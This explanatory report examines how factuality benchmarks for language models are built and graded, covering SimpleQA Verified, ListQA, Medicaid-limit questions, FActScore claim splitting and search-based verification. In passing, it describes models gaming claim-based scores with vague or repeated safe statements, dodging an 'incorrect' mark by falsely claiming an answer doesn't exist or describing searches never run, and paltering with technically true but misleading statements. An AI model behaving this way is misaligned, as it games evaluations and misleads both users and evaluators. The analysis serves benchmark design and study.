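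That is four times the share of faulty questions that Wei and colleagues had estimated, but the figures are hard to compare. The 12 percent may overstate the problem in the original set, because the earlier steps favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and questions with wrong stored answers are especially likely to be among them. But it also leaves out the stored answers that the team corrected, and counting those would raise the figure.

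Allowing a margin of error in numeric answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4, with the same model and questions. On 1,073 questions, that is about 20 replies changed from wrong to right. Counts up to 50 must still be exact, but most numbers from 51 to 10,000 may be off by about 1 percent, and larger ones by about 5 percent. For example, a model wrote that 8,333 UN Volunteers served around the world in 2019, where the stored answer was 8,282. The old grader marked this incorrect, but it falls within the new range of 8,199 to 8,365.

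The ranges are sensible for figures that sources round or count differently, but they sometimes conflict with the question. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The stored answer is 2,111,578, and a model replied 2,111,532. The old rule treated this reply like a wild guess, which seems harsh. But the new rule accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so a reply can be wrong by 100,000 visitors and still pass.

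In the last step, the team dropped 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly, so that future models would have room to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell to 55.6, close to where it had started. The average score across all the models tested also hardly changed, because removing faulty questions made the test easier and selecting difficult ones made it harder again. But GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o was one of the three models whose errors decided which questions stayed, which probably explains much of its loss.

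### Replies that confuse the grader

The team also looked for replies that OpenAI's grader handled inconsistently. They had it grade each reply ten times, on a setting that made its verdicts more variable, and read the replies on which it disagreed with itself most. *SimpleQA Verified* gives four examples:

- *A correct answer with something added.* Asked who was governor of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he had served until 27 May 1950.
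- *An approximate number.* The stored answer for how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913 is 200. A model replied that she could classify three per minute, or 180 per hour.
- *A failed search.* Asked for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988, a model replied that it could not find him in the football databases it had access to. The stored answer is Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo.
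- *A denial that the answer exists.* Asked how many years Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*, a model replied that the series doesn't give an exact number. The stored answer is 7.

The grader probably wavered over Cannon because "200" doesn't show how many significant figures it has. An answer of 180 passes if it has one, since 180 rounds to 200, but fails if it has three. Storing a range of accepted answers removes this ambiguity.

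Under Google's revised instructions, only the part of a reply that directly answers the question counts, unless another part contradicts the stored answer. The reply about Assam gives the right name, so it should pass. But either the question or the reply has the wrong end date. If the reply is wrong, the model has made a false statement about Sri Prakasa that the score does not record. Such unrecorded errors matter more as models give longer replies to short questions.

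The revised instructions treat replies like the last two as not attempted. That is reasonable for a plain "I don't know", but these replies also make claims. If the stored answer about Burt is right, the claim that the series gives no number is false. The footballer reply describes a database search, which the model could not have done without a search tool. If graders judge only the direct answer, a model can avoid being marked "incorrect" by making a false claim about what information exists.

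OpenAI's and Google's grading instructions also treat hedged replies differently. Suppose a model guesses in a single reply that Obama's daughters are either Malia and Sasha, Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. A grader following OpenAI's instructions marks the reply incorrect, while one following Google's marks it not attempted if the model doesn't settle on one pair. Two laboratories could therefore report different error rates for the same replies and stored answers.

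### Newer scores

Gemini 2.5 Pro led the first results on the 1,000 questions in 2025, ahead of GPT-5, which had an F1 of 52.3. In December of that year, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reported 72.1 percent correct for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models answered from memory, because search makes the questions too easy.

Epoch AI, a research group, runs *SimpleQA Verified* and reports the plain percentage correct instead of F1. In August 2026 it began telling models that the questions were a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer. Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82 percent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 percent, so the scores had partly measured how readily each model guessed. Epoch withdrew its older scores, which are not comparable with the new ones. It also suspects that the training data for Alibaba's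 Qwen3-Max-Instruct included the benchmark. A model trained on the benchmark could reproduce the stored answers, including any wrong ones, without having learned much else about the subjects.

A model that does well on short questions may still get the same facts wrong in longer text. Wei and colleagues left this question open, and *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested it by asking 16 models for the same facts both in separate questions and as part of a complex request. A model might, for example, give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where the fact came in the answer, and correct statements tended to come in runs, as did incorrect ones.

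### Questions with several correct answers

The question about Lennon's Rolls-Royce is faulty only because SimpleQA allows one answer. A test could ask for every year in which the fair displayed the car and store both years. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) has 9,045 questions of this kind, whose answers are lists of three to ten items. One asks which songs earned Bruce Springsteen a Grammy for best rock song from 2000 to 2024, and in which years. The stored list on the project page is "The Rising" (2003), "Radio Nowhere" (2008) and "Girls in Their Summer Clothes" (2009).

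Grading a list takes more steps than grading a name:

1. A program separates the reply into items.
2. It pairs each item with at most one stored item, choosing the pairs so that their words overlap as much as possible.
3. A grader model marks each pair correct or incorrect. Items without a partner are incorrect.
4. The program calculates precision, the share of the model's items that are correct, and recall, the share of the stored items that the model found. Their harmonic mean is the score.

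Suppose a model lists four songs for Springsteen, two of them correct with the right years. Its precision is 2/4 and its recall 2/3, so

F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 2/3) ÷ (1/2 + 2/3) = 4/7, or about 57 percent.

SimpleQA's grader would mark such a reply incorrect. In this design, an invented song lowers precision and an omitted one lowers recall, but the combined score doesn't show which happened. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that their grader's F1 scores correlated closely (0.965) with those from people who graded 3,313 items by hand.

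Models do much worse on these lists than on single facts. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 36.5 percent. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave models the Wikipedia page behind each question, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6 to 84.7 percent, and the score of Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller Google model, rose from 16.0 to 80.5 percent. This suggests that the models mostly lack the facts, not the ability to arrange them in a list.

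A stored list also has to be complete. If it leaves out a correct item, a model that gives that item gets a lower precision score for a true statement. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked 481 of their questions and found errors in 8, or 1.7 percent, but they compared each list only with the Wikipedia table from which an annotator had made it. They checked that the lists were faithful to the tables, so they would not have found an award that a table omitted.

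### Answers that expire

Stored answers can also become wrong after they are checked. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five widely used factuality benchmarks and found that a considerable portion of their questions were out of date. According to Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, the study found that 24 to 64 percent of the time-sensitive questions had outdated stored answers, depending on the dataset. They add that this inflates scores. This can happen when a model with old training data repeats the old answer and passes. A newer model that gives the current answer fails, so the benchmark may rank the two in the wrong order.

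Lists expire faster than single answers because one change is enough to spoil them. If each item has a probability *p* of becoming outdated within a year, and the items change independently, a list of *n* items is still entirely correct after a year with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 2 percent, a single answer remains correct 98 percent of the time, but a list of ten remains entirely correct only 82 percent of the time.

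Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran deal with this through wording. An annotator would ask which Flying Star Cafe locations opened from 2000 to 2024, instead of asking for its locations, so new branches don't change the answer. This resembles Wei and colleagues' rule about television seasons, but puts a range of years in the question. The wording keeps a stored answer from becoming false just because time passes, though the answer could still change if somebody corrects the historical record or a sports body annuls an old result.

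But such a benchmark leaves out many of the questions people ask, such as which branches of a restaurant are open now. To include these questions, the test's maintainers have to record a date with each stored answer and update the answer when it changes.

### Right in Iowa, wrong in Oklahoma

Other facts depend on place and definition as well as time. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, has income limits that vary by state and year. States express these limits as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Some published percentages include a "disregard", five percentage points of income that don't count against an applicant, and others don't. "The limit for parents is 41 percent" is neither true nor false until somebody specifies the state, the year and whether the figure includes the disregard.

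Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, writes this dependence as a function. Let

- *q* be the quantity, such as the income limit for parents,
- *j* the jurisdiction, such as Oklahoma,
- *t* the time, such as July 2025, and
- *d* the definition, such as a limit that includes the disregard.

*G*(*q*, *j*, *t*, *d*) is the value that the rules set for that combination. An answer *A* to a question about the same combination is correct if and only if

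*A* = *G*(*q*, *j*, *t*, *d*).

The value may be a number, a yes or no, a category or a set. Correctness then depends on both the answer and the context, so an answer that is correct in one context can be wrong in another.

This helps to separate the faults in SimpleQA. The question about the distance between two cities leaves out *d* because it doesn't specify road or air, and adding that context would fix it. The value for the Rolls-Royce question is a set, but SimpleQA stores only one member, so storing a list would fix it. Neither change would help with the question about Nixon's retirement, because its context is already complete and the sources disagree about the value. Like the question about Louis Armstrong's birthday, it needs a policy for handling conflicting sources.

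When asked for Oklahoma's limit for parents in July 2025, Claude Sonnet 5.5 incorrectly answered 41 percent. That was Iowa's limit at the time and Oklahoma's in 2018. It also matches Oklahoma's limit for 2022 under the other way of treating the disregard. Researchers counting confusions between states would include this error, as would researchers counting outdated answers, but the number alone doesn't establish either explanation. Feng labels such an error ambiguous and keeps every match.

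In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 305 percent as the limit for pregnant women in Massachusetts, where the correct figure is 205 percent. The model may have confused Massachusetts with Missouri or West Virginia, which both have a limit of 305 percent, or it may have just gotten one digit wrong.

### Why a value does not reveal its source

Feng proves that no analysis of the answer's value can resolve such cases. Suppose a wrong answer *A* to a question *x* matches rules from two different sources, and let *R* be the set of rules the evaluator has on record.

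1. If the model drew on the first source, the evaluator has *x*, *A* and *R*.
2. If the model drew on the second source, the evaluator has exactly the same *x*, *A* and *R*, because both sources give the value *A*.
3. A procedure that uses only *x*, *A* and *R* therefore returns the same result in both cases.
4. If that result names one source, it is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

The proof applies only to procedures that use nothing else. An evaluator who also has a record of which pages the model retrieved, for example, could sometimes tell the sources apart. An evaluator can also assume that errors usually come from the state in the question. This assumption may often lead to the right source, but the answer alone doesn't support it.

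Yes-or-no questions make the problem worse. Feng rewrote the Medicaid questions to ask whether a limit exceeds a threshold and gave them to seven models. There were 910 wrong answers that a model gave consistently, and all of them matched more than one source. Each matched about 50 on average, because roughly half the states share any given answer.

### How the records change the count of errors

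The records an evaluator collects also affect which errors a study reports. Feng asked nine models for three Medicaid limits in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 153 questions in all. Each model answered twice, and the main analysis includes only answers that were the same both times. Of these, 981 were wrong.

When the evaluator had only other states' current limits on record, 58.6 percent of the wrong answers matched only other states' limits. Feng then added records for the asked state in three stages. The first added some of its past limits and its limits under the other definition, the second added all its limits from 2018 to 2024, and the third added the other numbers in its data book entries. The share that matched only other states fell to 33.1 percent, because the answers that dropped out now matched an added record as well as another state's limit. For Claude Sonnet 5.5,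 the count fell from 37 of 62 wrong answers to 8.

Some of this fall was inevitable, because a longer list of numbers produces more accidental matches. To estimate how much, Feng shuffled each model's answers among the states and repeated the count. The share then fell by 15.1 percentage points, compared with 25.5 for the real answers. The difference of 10.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 7.0 to 13.8) suggests that some wrong answers are connected with the records of the state in question. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for nearly all of the difference. Of Claude's wrong answers, 77.4 percent matched some record of the state in question, compared with 19.0 percent after shuffling. The least accurate models showed no such connection, and several of them gave the same number for most states.

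Feng also tested the method on errors whose cause was known. Feng gave seven models a question about a state's limit, along with a reference entry giving that state's outdated 2018 limit, and analyzed the replies that repeated the old value. When the records contained only other states' limits, half of these replies matched nothing and the other half wrongly appeared to be confusions with another state. After Feng added the old limits to the records, 49.4 percent of the replies were labeled correctly and the rest were ambiguous.

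Checking wrong answers against more records can make a category of error larger or smaller. Feng reanalysed answers from FiscalQA Pro, a benchmark that asks for amounts in French tax law on stated dates. In one set-up, the models could retrieve only the current versions of the law. When Feng compared the wrong answers with recorded amounts for a few dates, 1.0 percent matched only amounts from another time. The share was 79.5 percent when the records included every other version of each article, and it fell to 65.6 percent after Feng added the other amounts in the version that applied. About 60 percent of the wrong answers were amounts that appear in today's law but not in the law for the date in the question, so a grader that checked them against the retrieved page would have found the numbers there.

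## Splitting a long answer into single claims

A request for a biography can produce dozens of statements, too many to check against one stored answer. If the whole reply got a single verdict, a biography with one wrong date would fail just like one that is mostly invented. Sentences are also too large a unit. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

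### How FActScore works

FActScore is the share of atomic claims in a model's answers that a chosen source supports. Min and colleagues call these claims "atomic facts", although many of them are false. They first calculated the score by hand:

1. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure.
2. They asked each model for a biography of each person and set aside replies in which the model declined to answer.
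3. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, split each biography into atomic claims, and human annotators revised the list.
4. Other annotators looked up each claim in English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant.

For an answer *y* with a list of claims *A*, and a source *C*,

*f*(*y*) = number of claims in *A* that *C* supports ÷ number of claims in *A*.

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answered. Suppose a model writes this biography:

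*Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician who taught in Bologna. He published axioms for arithmetic and proved that arithmetic is incomplete. He died in 1932.*

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Peano was Italian. | Yes |
| Peano was a mathematician. | Yes |
| Peano taught in Bologna. | No |
| Peano published axioms for arithmetic. | Yes |
| Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. | No |
| Peano died in 1932. | Yes |

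The source supports four of the six claims, so the biography scores 4/6, or 67 percent.

In the original study, InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent. These figures count irrelevant claims as failures. Without those claims, ChatGPT would have scored about 65 percent and PerplexityAI about 85 percent. PerplexityAI's score rises more because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

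Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions fairly well. The second assumption is doubtful even for biographies, since a wrong birthplace lowers a model's score as much as a wrong profession.

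### One text, several scores

A grader could reasonably use a different list from these six claims, and the score would change. If the grader keeps "Peano was an Italian mathematician" as a single claim, the score falls to 3/5, or 60 percent. If the grader instead adds "Peano taught" to the original list, which is true and follows from the first sentence, the score rises to 5/7, or 71 percent. If the grader scores whole sentences, only the last one passes, and the score is 33 percent.

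A single sentence can vary even more. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage, who designed early computing machines, was English and is not known as a food critic. Here are two ways to split the sentence:

- "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic". Both claims are false, so the score is 0.
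- "Babbage was a mathematician", "Babbage was a philosopher", "Babbage was a food critic" and "Babbage was French". Two of the four are true, so the score is 50 percent.

Wanner and colleagues prefer the second split because it shows which parts are wrong. But it is hard to know when to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, split a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags into one claim for each state, and point out that someone could go on to extract "California exists".

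Wanner and colleagues ran seven splitting methods on the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44, and the average FActScore from 24.1 to 35.3 percent. The lowest score came from a method based on grammatical analysis, which produced claims such as "Rights are civil". The other six methods averaged between 33.0 and 35.3 percent, and the methods with the fewest and the most claims both averaged 33.0. A longer list raises the score only if the extra claims are true more often than the rest.

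A model can exploit this by adding vague statements that are almost certain to be true or by repeating the safest facts in other words. *Core* (2024) describes both tricks and proposes counting only claims that are informative and not repeated. The splitter can also inflate the score by itself. In an example from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), an earlier method called SAFE split one remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

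Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measured how much irrelevant claims contribute. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, separately with five methods meant to make models more factual, and compared the results with the original. Every version except one that gave very short answers put true but irrelevant claims into 36 to 46 percent of its biographies. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for other requests. These are upper limits, because people who checked the filter agreed with only 55 percent of its removals. They also found that two runs of the same splitter on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

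### Giving each claim its context back

"He taught in Bologna" has no definite truth condition on its own, because the sentence doesn't specify who "he" is. FActScore's splitter sometimes left such pronouns in place. For instance, it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty.

To check whether a claim can be understood on its own, *TriQua* (2026) has a grader look for pronouns, phrases such as "the study" and relative dates such as "next year". A name such as "the Moon" needs no explanation, and a claim also passes if the original text was just as vague. Current models seem to avoid most of these problems. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found only 13 that still needed the surrounding text. All but one of the 410 agreed with the answer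 they came from.

A reader may not be able to tell from a claim alone whether it is missing important context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a grader might find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and mark it false. By contrast, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency looks incomplete, but it can only be about the US Supreme Court.

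They therefore propose testing whether the missing context changes the verdict. A program writes a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searches for evidence for each version separately, and compares the results. They tested claims that four splitting methods had extracted from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. Depending on the method and the search engine, the verdict changed in an undesirable way for 11.5 to 13.5 percent of the claims. For their own method with Google Search, 6.5 percent of claims lost their support when the context was added, and 5.0 percent gained it. In another 5.8 percent, the longer version failed only because its search missed evidence that the shorter version's search had found. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, so a score can look stable even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

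Restoring context also works against splitting, because a claim with its context restored contains several facts again, as Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) point out in *DnDScore*. For example, a splitter might produce "Peano, who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, taught in Turin". The added description is false, but the claim under test, that Peano taught in Turin, is true. To avoid this problem, they have the grader judge the short claim using its context, without treating the context as part of the claim.

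### Opinions, advice and vague sentences

FActScore's splitter extracts everything, which causes few problems in a biography but many in ordinary answers. Song and colleagues give the example of an explanation that compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape. No source will support the comparison, so the model loses points for including it, even though it is meant to make the explanation clearer. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It ignores advice, fiction and opinions. VeriScore's splitter also receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so that it can replace pronouns.

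Three people compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93 percent of 360 judgments. In answers from GPT-4, VeriScore found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories. It also takes account of how much an answer says. If an answer has *S* supported claims out of *T*, then

- precision is *S*/*T*,
- recall is *S*/*K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*, and
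- the score is the harmonic mean of the two.

*K* is the median number of claims in all the answers under comparison. For the biography of Peano, precision is 4/6. If *K* is 4, recall is 1 and the score is 80 percent. If *K* is 10, recall is 0.4 and the score is 50 percent. Adding models that make more claims per answer can therefore lower a model's score. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models could move a model's score by more than 10 points, even with identical answers. VeriScore is still used, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), with GPT-5 as the grader.

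Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, has three stages:

1. *Selection.* A model decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the rest.
2. *Disambiguation.* It looks for words or grammar that allow more than one reading and checks whether the question and nearby sentences settle the matter. If readers would probably not agree on one reading, it discards the whole sentence.
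3. *Decomposition.* It splits what remains into claims and puts any context it has inferred in brackets.

An example for the second stage is a sentence that credits AI with progress in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two firms, Company A and Company B. It could mean that each company benefited in both areas or in only one. If the text describes Company A as a maker of solar panels and Company B as a firm that saves water on farms, each probably benefited in only one. If the text calls both "environmental pioneers", Claimify drops the sentence.

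A selective splitter can miss claims that should be checked. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, 99 percent of the claims from both Claimify and VeriScore followed from the original text, but VeriScore's claims covered only 56 percent of the verifiable information in the answers, compared with 88 percent for Claimify. SAFE and the splitter used in *DnDScore* extracted too much, taking claims from more than 90 percent of the sentences that contained nothing verifiable. A false statement that the splitter misses can't lower the score. Under Claimify's rule, neither can a sentence that is too ambiguous to judge, so a model might improve its score by being less clear.

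Later methods have similar filters. *MAD-Fact* (2025) removes instructions, suggestions and subjective statements. But it is not always obvious which statements to remove. In *FECT* (2025), people checked claims about customer service calls, and they disagreed mainly about the customer's feelings and about how things mentioned in the call were related. They could agree that a customer was satisfied when the customer's words implied it, but they disagreed about a claim of frustration that no message implied.

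### Whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate

Splitting should help a grader notice errors. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that when evidence strongly supports two parts of a three-part claim, a grader may overlook that the evidence contradicts the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same mistake where a splitter had left compound claims whole.

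The measured benefit is less consistent. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in accuracy for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller graders, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into smaller questions made the verdicts worse, mostly because some questions led the grader away from the main point. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggests why results differ. Accuracy (measured as F1) rose by 0.06 when each part of a claim came with its own evidence, but hardly changed when all parts shared the evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, poorly split claims lowered F1 by 0.07. The benefit therefore depends on how a test finds evidence as well as how it splits claims.

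These studies test whether a grader reaches the right verdict on a whole claim, so they need a rule for combining the verdicts on its parts. In *CREDENCE*, a claim counts as refuted if any part of it is refuted. By that rule the biography of Peano is false as a whole, whereas FActScore gives it a score of 67 percent.

### When true claims make a misleading paragraph

A high FActScore is supposed to mean that the text is mostly accurate. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, state the assumption behind this, which is that a text must be true as a whole if every single claim in it is true. This is correct in logic when the claims are joined with "and", but a paragraph usually conveys more than that, and the extra content may be false. Their example is a biography that mixes facts about two people with the same name.

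A text can also convey something false by changing the order of events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, describe a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, although every event took place. Zheng and colleagues made 1,303 sets of such texts from summaries of books and television episodes. A program listed the events in each summary, shuffled them, and prompted a model to write them up as if they had happened in the new order.

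They then tested whether automatic graders gave the correct summaries higher scores than the shuffled ones, on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation. FActScore reached 50.5 with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as its grader. The same model reached 64.2 when it compared the complete texts. Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, multiplies the share of correct events by a score for their order. Suppose a text contains only the three events about Amy, with the outing moved from last place to first. Two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, so DoveScore gives the text 1/3, while FActScore gives it 1. In the experiment, DoveScore reached 65.3, only about one point more than GPT-4o-mini reached by comparing the complete texts.

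Splitting a sentence can remove its causal claim. "Peano died because he had taught the day before" contains two true statements, that he died and that he had taught the day before. If the splitter keeps only those, the grader never checks the false explanation. Song and colleagues give a more realistic example, the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. They think such a sentence cannot be split into atomic claims without losing essential context.

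An answer can also mislead by leaving things out, even if every claim in it is true. Min and colleagues quote a biography of Mary I of England whose statements are accurate, but which describes how she lost her place in the line of succession and not how she regained it and became queen. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the word "paltering" for technically true statements that mislead by leaving out important context. Emphasis can mislead too. If an answer about a drug makes nine true claims about its benefits and one about a fatal side effect, the formula gives all ten the same weight. VeriScore's recall doesn't solve this, because it counts how many true claims an answer contains and not which ones are missing.

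A better splitter could catch false order and false causes by writing out the missing claim ("the outing came before the violence") so that it can be checked. But when a text misleads through omission or emphasis, there is no false sentence to extract. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, accordingly treats truth and misleadingness as separate properties. It found no criterion that guarantees a split will preserve a claim's truth, and it notes that even a split that does may lose what the text implies. Tests for misleading omissions exist, such as the news previews in *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), but the task is hard for automatic graders. In *RCMN* (2026), models could often identify how readers would interpret a message but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, particularly when that depended on missing information.

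### Whether a biased score can still rank models

A developer comparing the accuracy of two models may not mind if a test is ten points too strict, as long as it is equally strict with both. Min and colleagues offer some evidence that such a test can still rank models correctly. They built two automatic versions of FActScore, which gave PerplexityAI 72.3 and 61.6 percent, compared with 71.5 percent from human annotators. Both versions ranked the three original models correctly. Across 12 models and a set of human-written biographies, the two versions' scores had a correlation of 0.99.

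Wanner and colleagues' comparison of seven splitting methods also found that the choice of method mostly didn't change how models ranked. Four of the methods put all 12 models in the same order, and all seven agreed on the order of the bottom four. Six put GPT-4 first, while the grammatical method put it third, behind ChatGPT and a version of Alpaca, an open model from 2023. Replacing FActScore's splitter with the grammatical method lowered GPT-4's score by 20 points but the smallest Alpaca model's by less than 10. The bias depended on how a model wrote, probably because GPT-4's sentences were harder to split.

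These models' scores ranged widely, from about 14 to 56 percent with FActScore's own splitter. The six versions of Llama that Amatya and colleagues compared mostly had much closer scores, and their ranking was less stable. When irrelevant claims no longer counted, the original model fell from second to fifth on biographies, and one of the trained versions fell from first to joint fourth on other requests. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so the ranking means little with or without the irrelevant claims.

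The version with very short answers shows how much a scoring rule can matter. On requests other than biographies, it usually wrote a single word, and the splitter extracted no claim from it. Its precision is 10 percent, the lowest of the six, if such answers count as zero, but 78 percent if they are left out, well above the roughly 60 percent of the others.

Researchers can also try to correct a known bias. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, trained a program to mark hallucinated words in 30 languages and measured its precision and recall in each. They used these figures and the number of words it marked to estimate how many words were really hallucinated. For example, if the program marks 100 words, 80 percent of its marks are right and it finds half of all hallucinated words, the estimate is 100 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 160. For five languages,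 estimates based on human annotations were similar to estimates based on errors that GPT-4 had inserted. But the correction uses the same precision and recall for every model in a language, so if the program misses a larger share of the errors in one model's writing than in another's, the corrected rates can still put the two models in the wrong order.

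## Checking claims against retrieved sources

After a splitter has broken an answer into single claims, the grader in many tests searches for evidence to check them against. The verdict therefore depends on what the search finds as well as on what the claim means.

### From a query to a verdict

For "Peano taught in Bologna", the process might go like this:

1. A model turns the claim into a search query, such as "Giuseppe Peano university posts".
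2. A search engine returns passages. One comes from a biography that places Peano at the University of Turin from the 1880s until his death. Another lists mathematicians who taught in Bologna, and he is not among them.
3. A model decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
4. The program records the verdict, preferably together with the query, the passages and the date.

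Neither passage explicitly rules out Bologna, so a grader could call the claim undecided, or call it contradicted because a biography would presumably mention a second university. Some graders can only choose between "supported" and "not supported", and they would mark the claim "not supported" in either case.

Researchers introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024 along with LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers. Many later tests adopted SAFE. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model writes a query based on the claim and any earlier results. A commercial service passes the query to Google and returns snippets, the few lines that appear under each link. After five rounds, the model decides whether the snippets support the claim. This works well for facts that encyclopedias cover. But a snippet can leave out the table or footnote that supports a true claim, so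 SAFE may mark the claim as unsupported. An ambiguous phrase in a snippet can also seem to support a false claim.

Fan and colleagues' grader for HalluHard also opens the pages. In each round it gets five candidate sources and usually selects up to two web pages and one PDF. It stops when it has enough evidence instead of always searching five times. A program then picks the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words, and the grader judges from those. So the grader has access to the full source but may not read all of it. If it can't decide, a model that runs its own web searches takes over.

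To compare graders with people, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time on whether the source supported the content. SAFE matched their consensus on 81.8 percent of the claims, an OpenAI model with web search on 84.9 percent, and the new grader on 87.9 percent. The sample is small, so the new grader's lead over SAFE is only seven or eight claims. All three graders matched the consensus at least 94 percent of the time on the easier question of whether the cited source was correct.

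### Why a supported claim can still be false

A program has to turn several passages into one verdict, and its rule for doing so can let a single bad passage decide. Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, set out the arithmetic of one such system. It searches the paragraphs of Wikipedia in two ways, by shared words and by similarity of meaning, and scales both scores to run from 0 to 1. A paragraph *e* gets the combined score

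*r*(*e*) = *α* × word score + (1 − *α*) × meaning score,

where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the words count. The highest-scoring paragraphs become the evidence.

A language model uses this evidence to draft 16 verdicts, and a smaller model checks them. For each paragraph, the smaller model estimates the probability that it supports the claim and the probability that it contradicts the claim. The system then takes two maxima:

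- *S*, the highest probability of support from any paragraph, and
- *C*, the highest probability of contradiction from any paragraph.

It converts *S* and *C* into "true", "false" or "uncertain" using thresholds of 0.60 and a margin of 0.10, and uses the label to help choose among the 16 drafts.

Suppose the search for "Peano taught in Bologna" also returns a page about a piano teacher with the same surname. The estimates might look like this:

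| Paragraph | Supports the claim | Contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Biography of Giuseppe Peano, who taught in Turin | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| List of mathematicians in Bologna, without Peano | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Page about Peano, a piano teacher in Bologna | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Here *S* is 0.95 and *C* is 0.45, so the comparison favours "true". The two paragraphs about mathematicians can't override the one about the piano teacher, because the comparison uses only the highest value of each kind. The system also counts support from several paragraphs, but gives it a third of the weight.

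On FEVER, a large set of claims that people checked against Wikipedia, this system raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 74.5 to 84.7 percent. It can also return "uncertain" when it estimates that its verdict has less than a 60 percent chance of being right. But when Dixit and Pandey went through 250 of its errors, they found that the main remaining problem was retrieval, especially evidence about the wrong person or thing. Caution of this kind doesn't reliably prevent such errors, since the page about the piano teacher really does support the sentence if one ignores who "Peano" is. (The same confusion can occur in the answer itself, when a model merges the biographies of two people.)

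The rule's arithmetic also sets a policy for conflicting sources. For the claim that Louis Armstrong was born on 4 July 1900, one page might give *S* = 0.95 and another *C* = 0.95, and the result would presumably be "uncertain". If the second page mentions the baptismal record less directly, so that *C* is only 0.70, the claim probably passes. It would then pass because the first page is worded more clearly, even though the baptismal record may be the better evidence.

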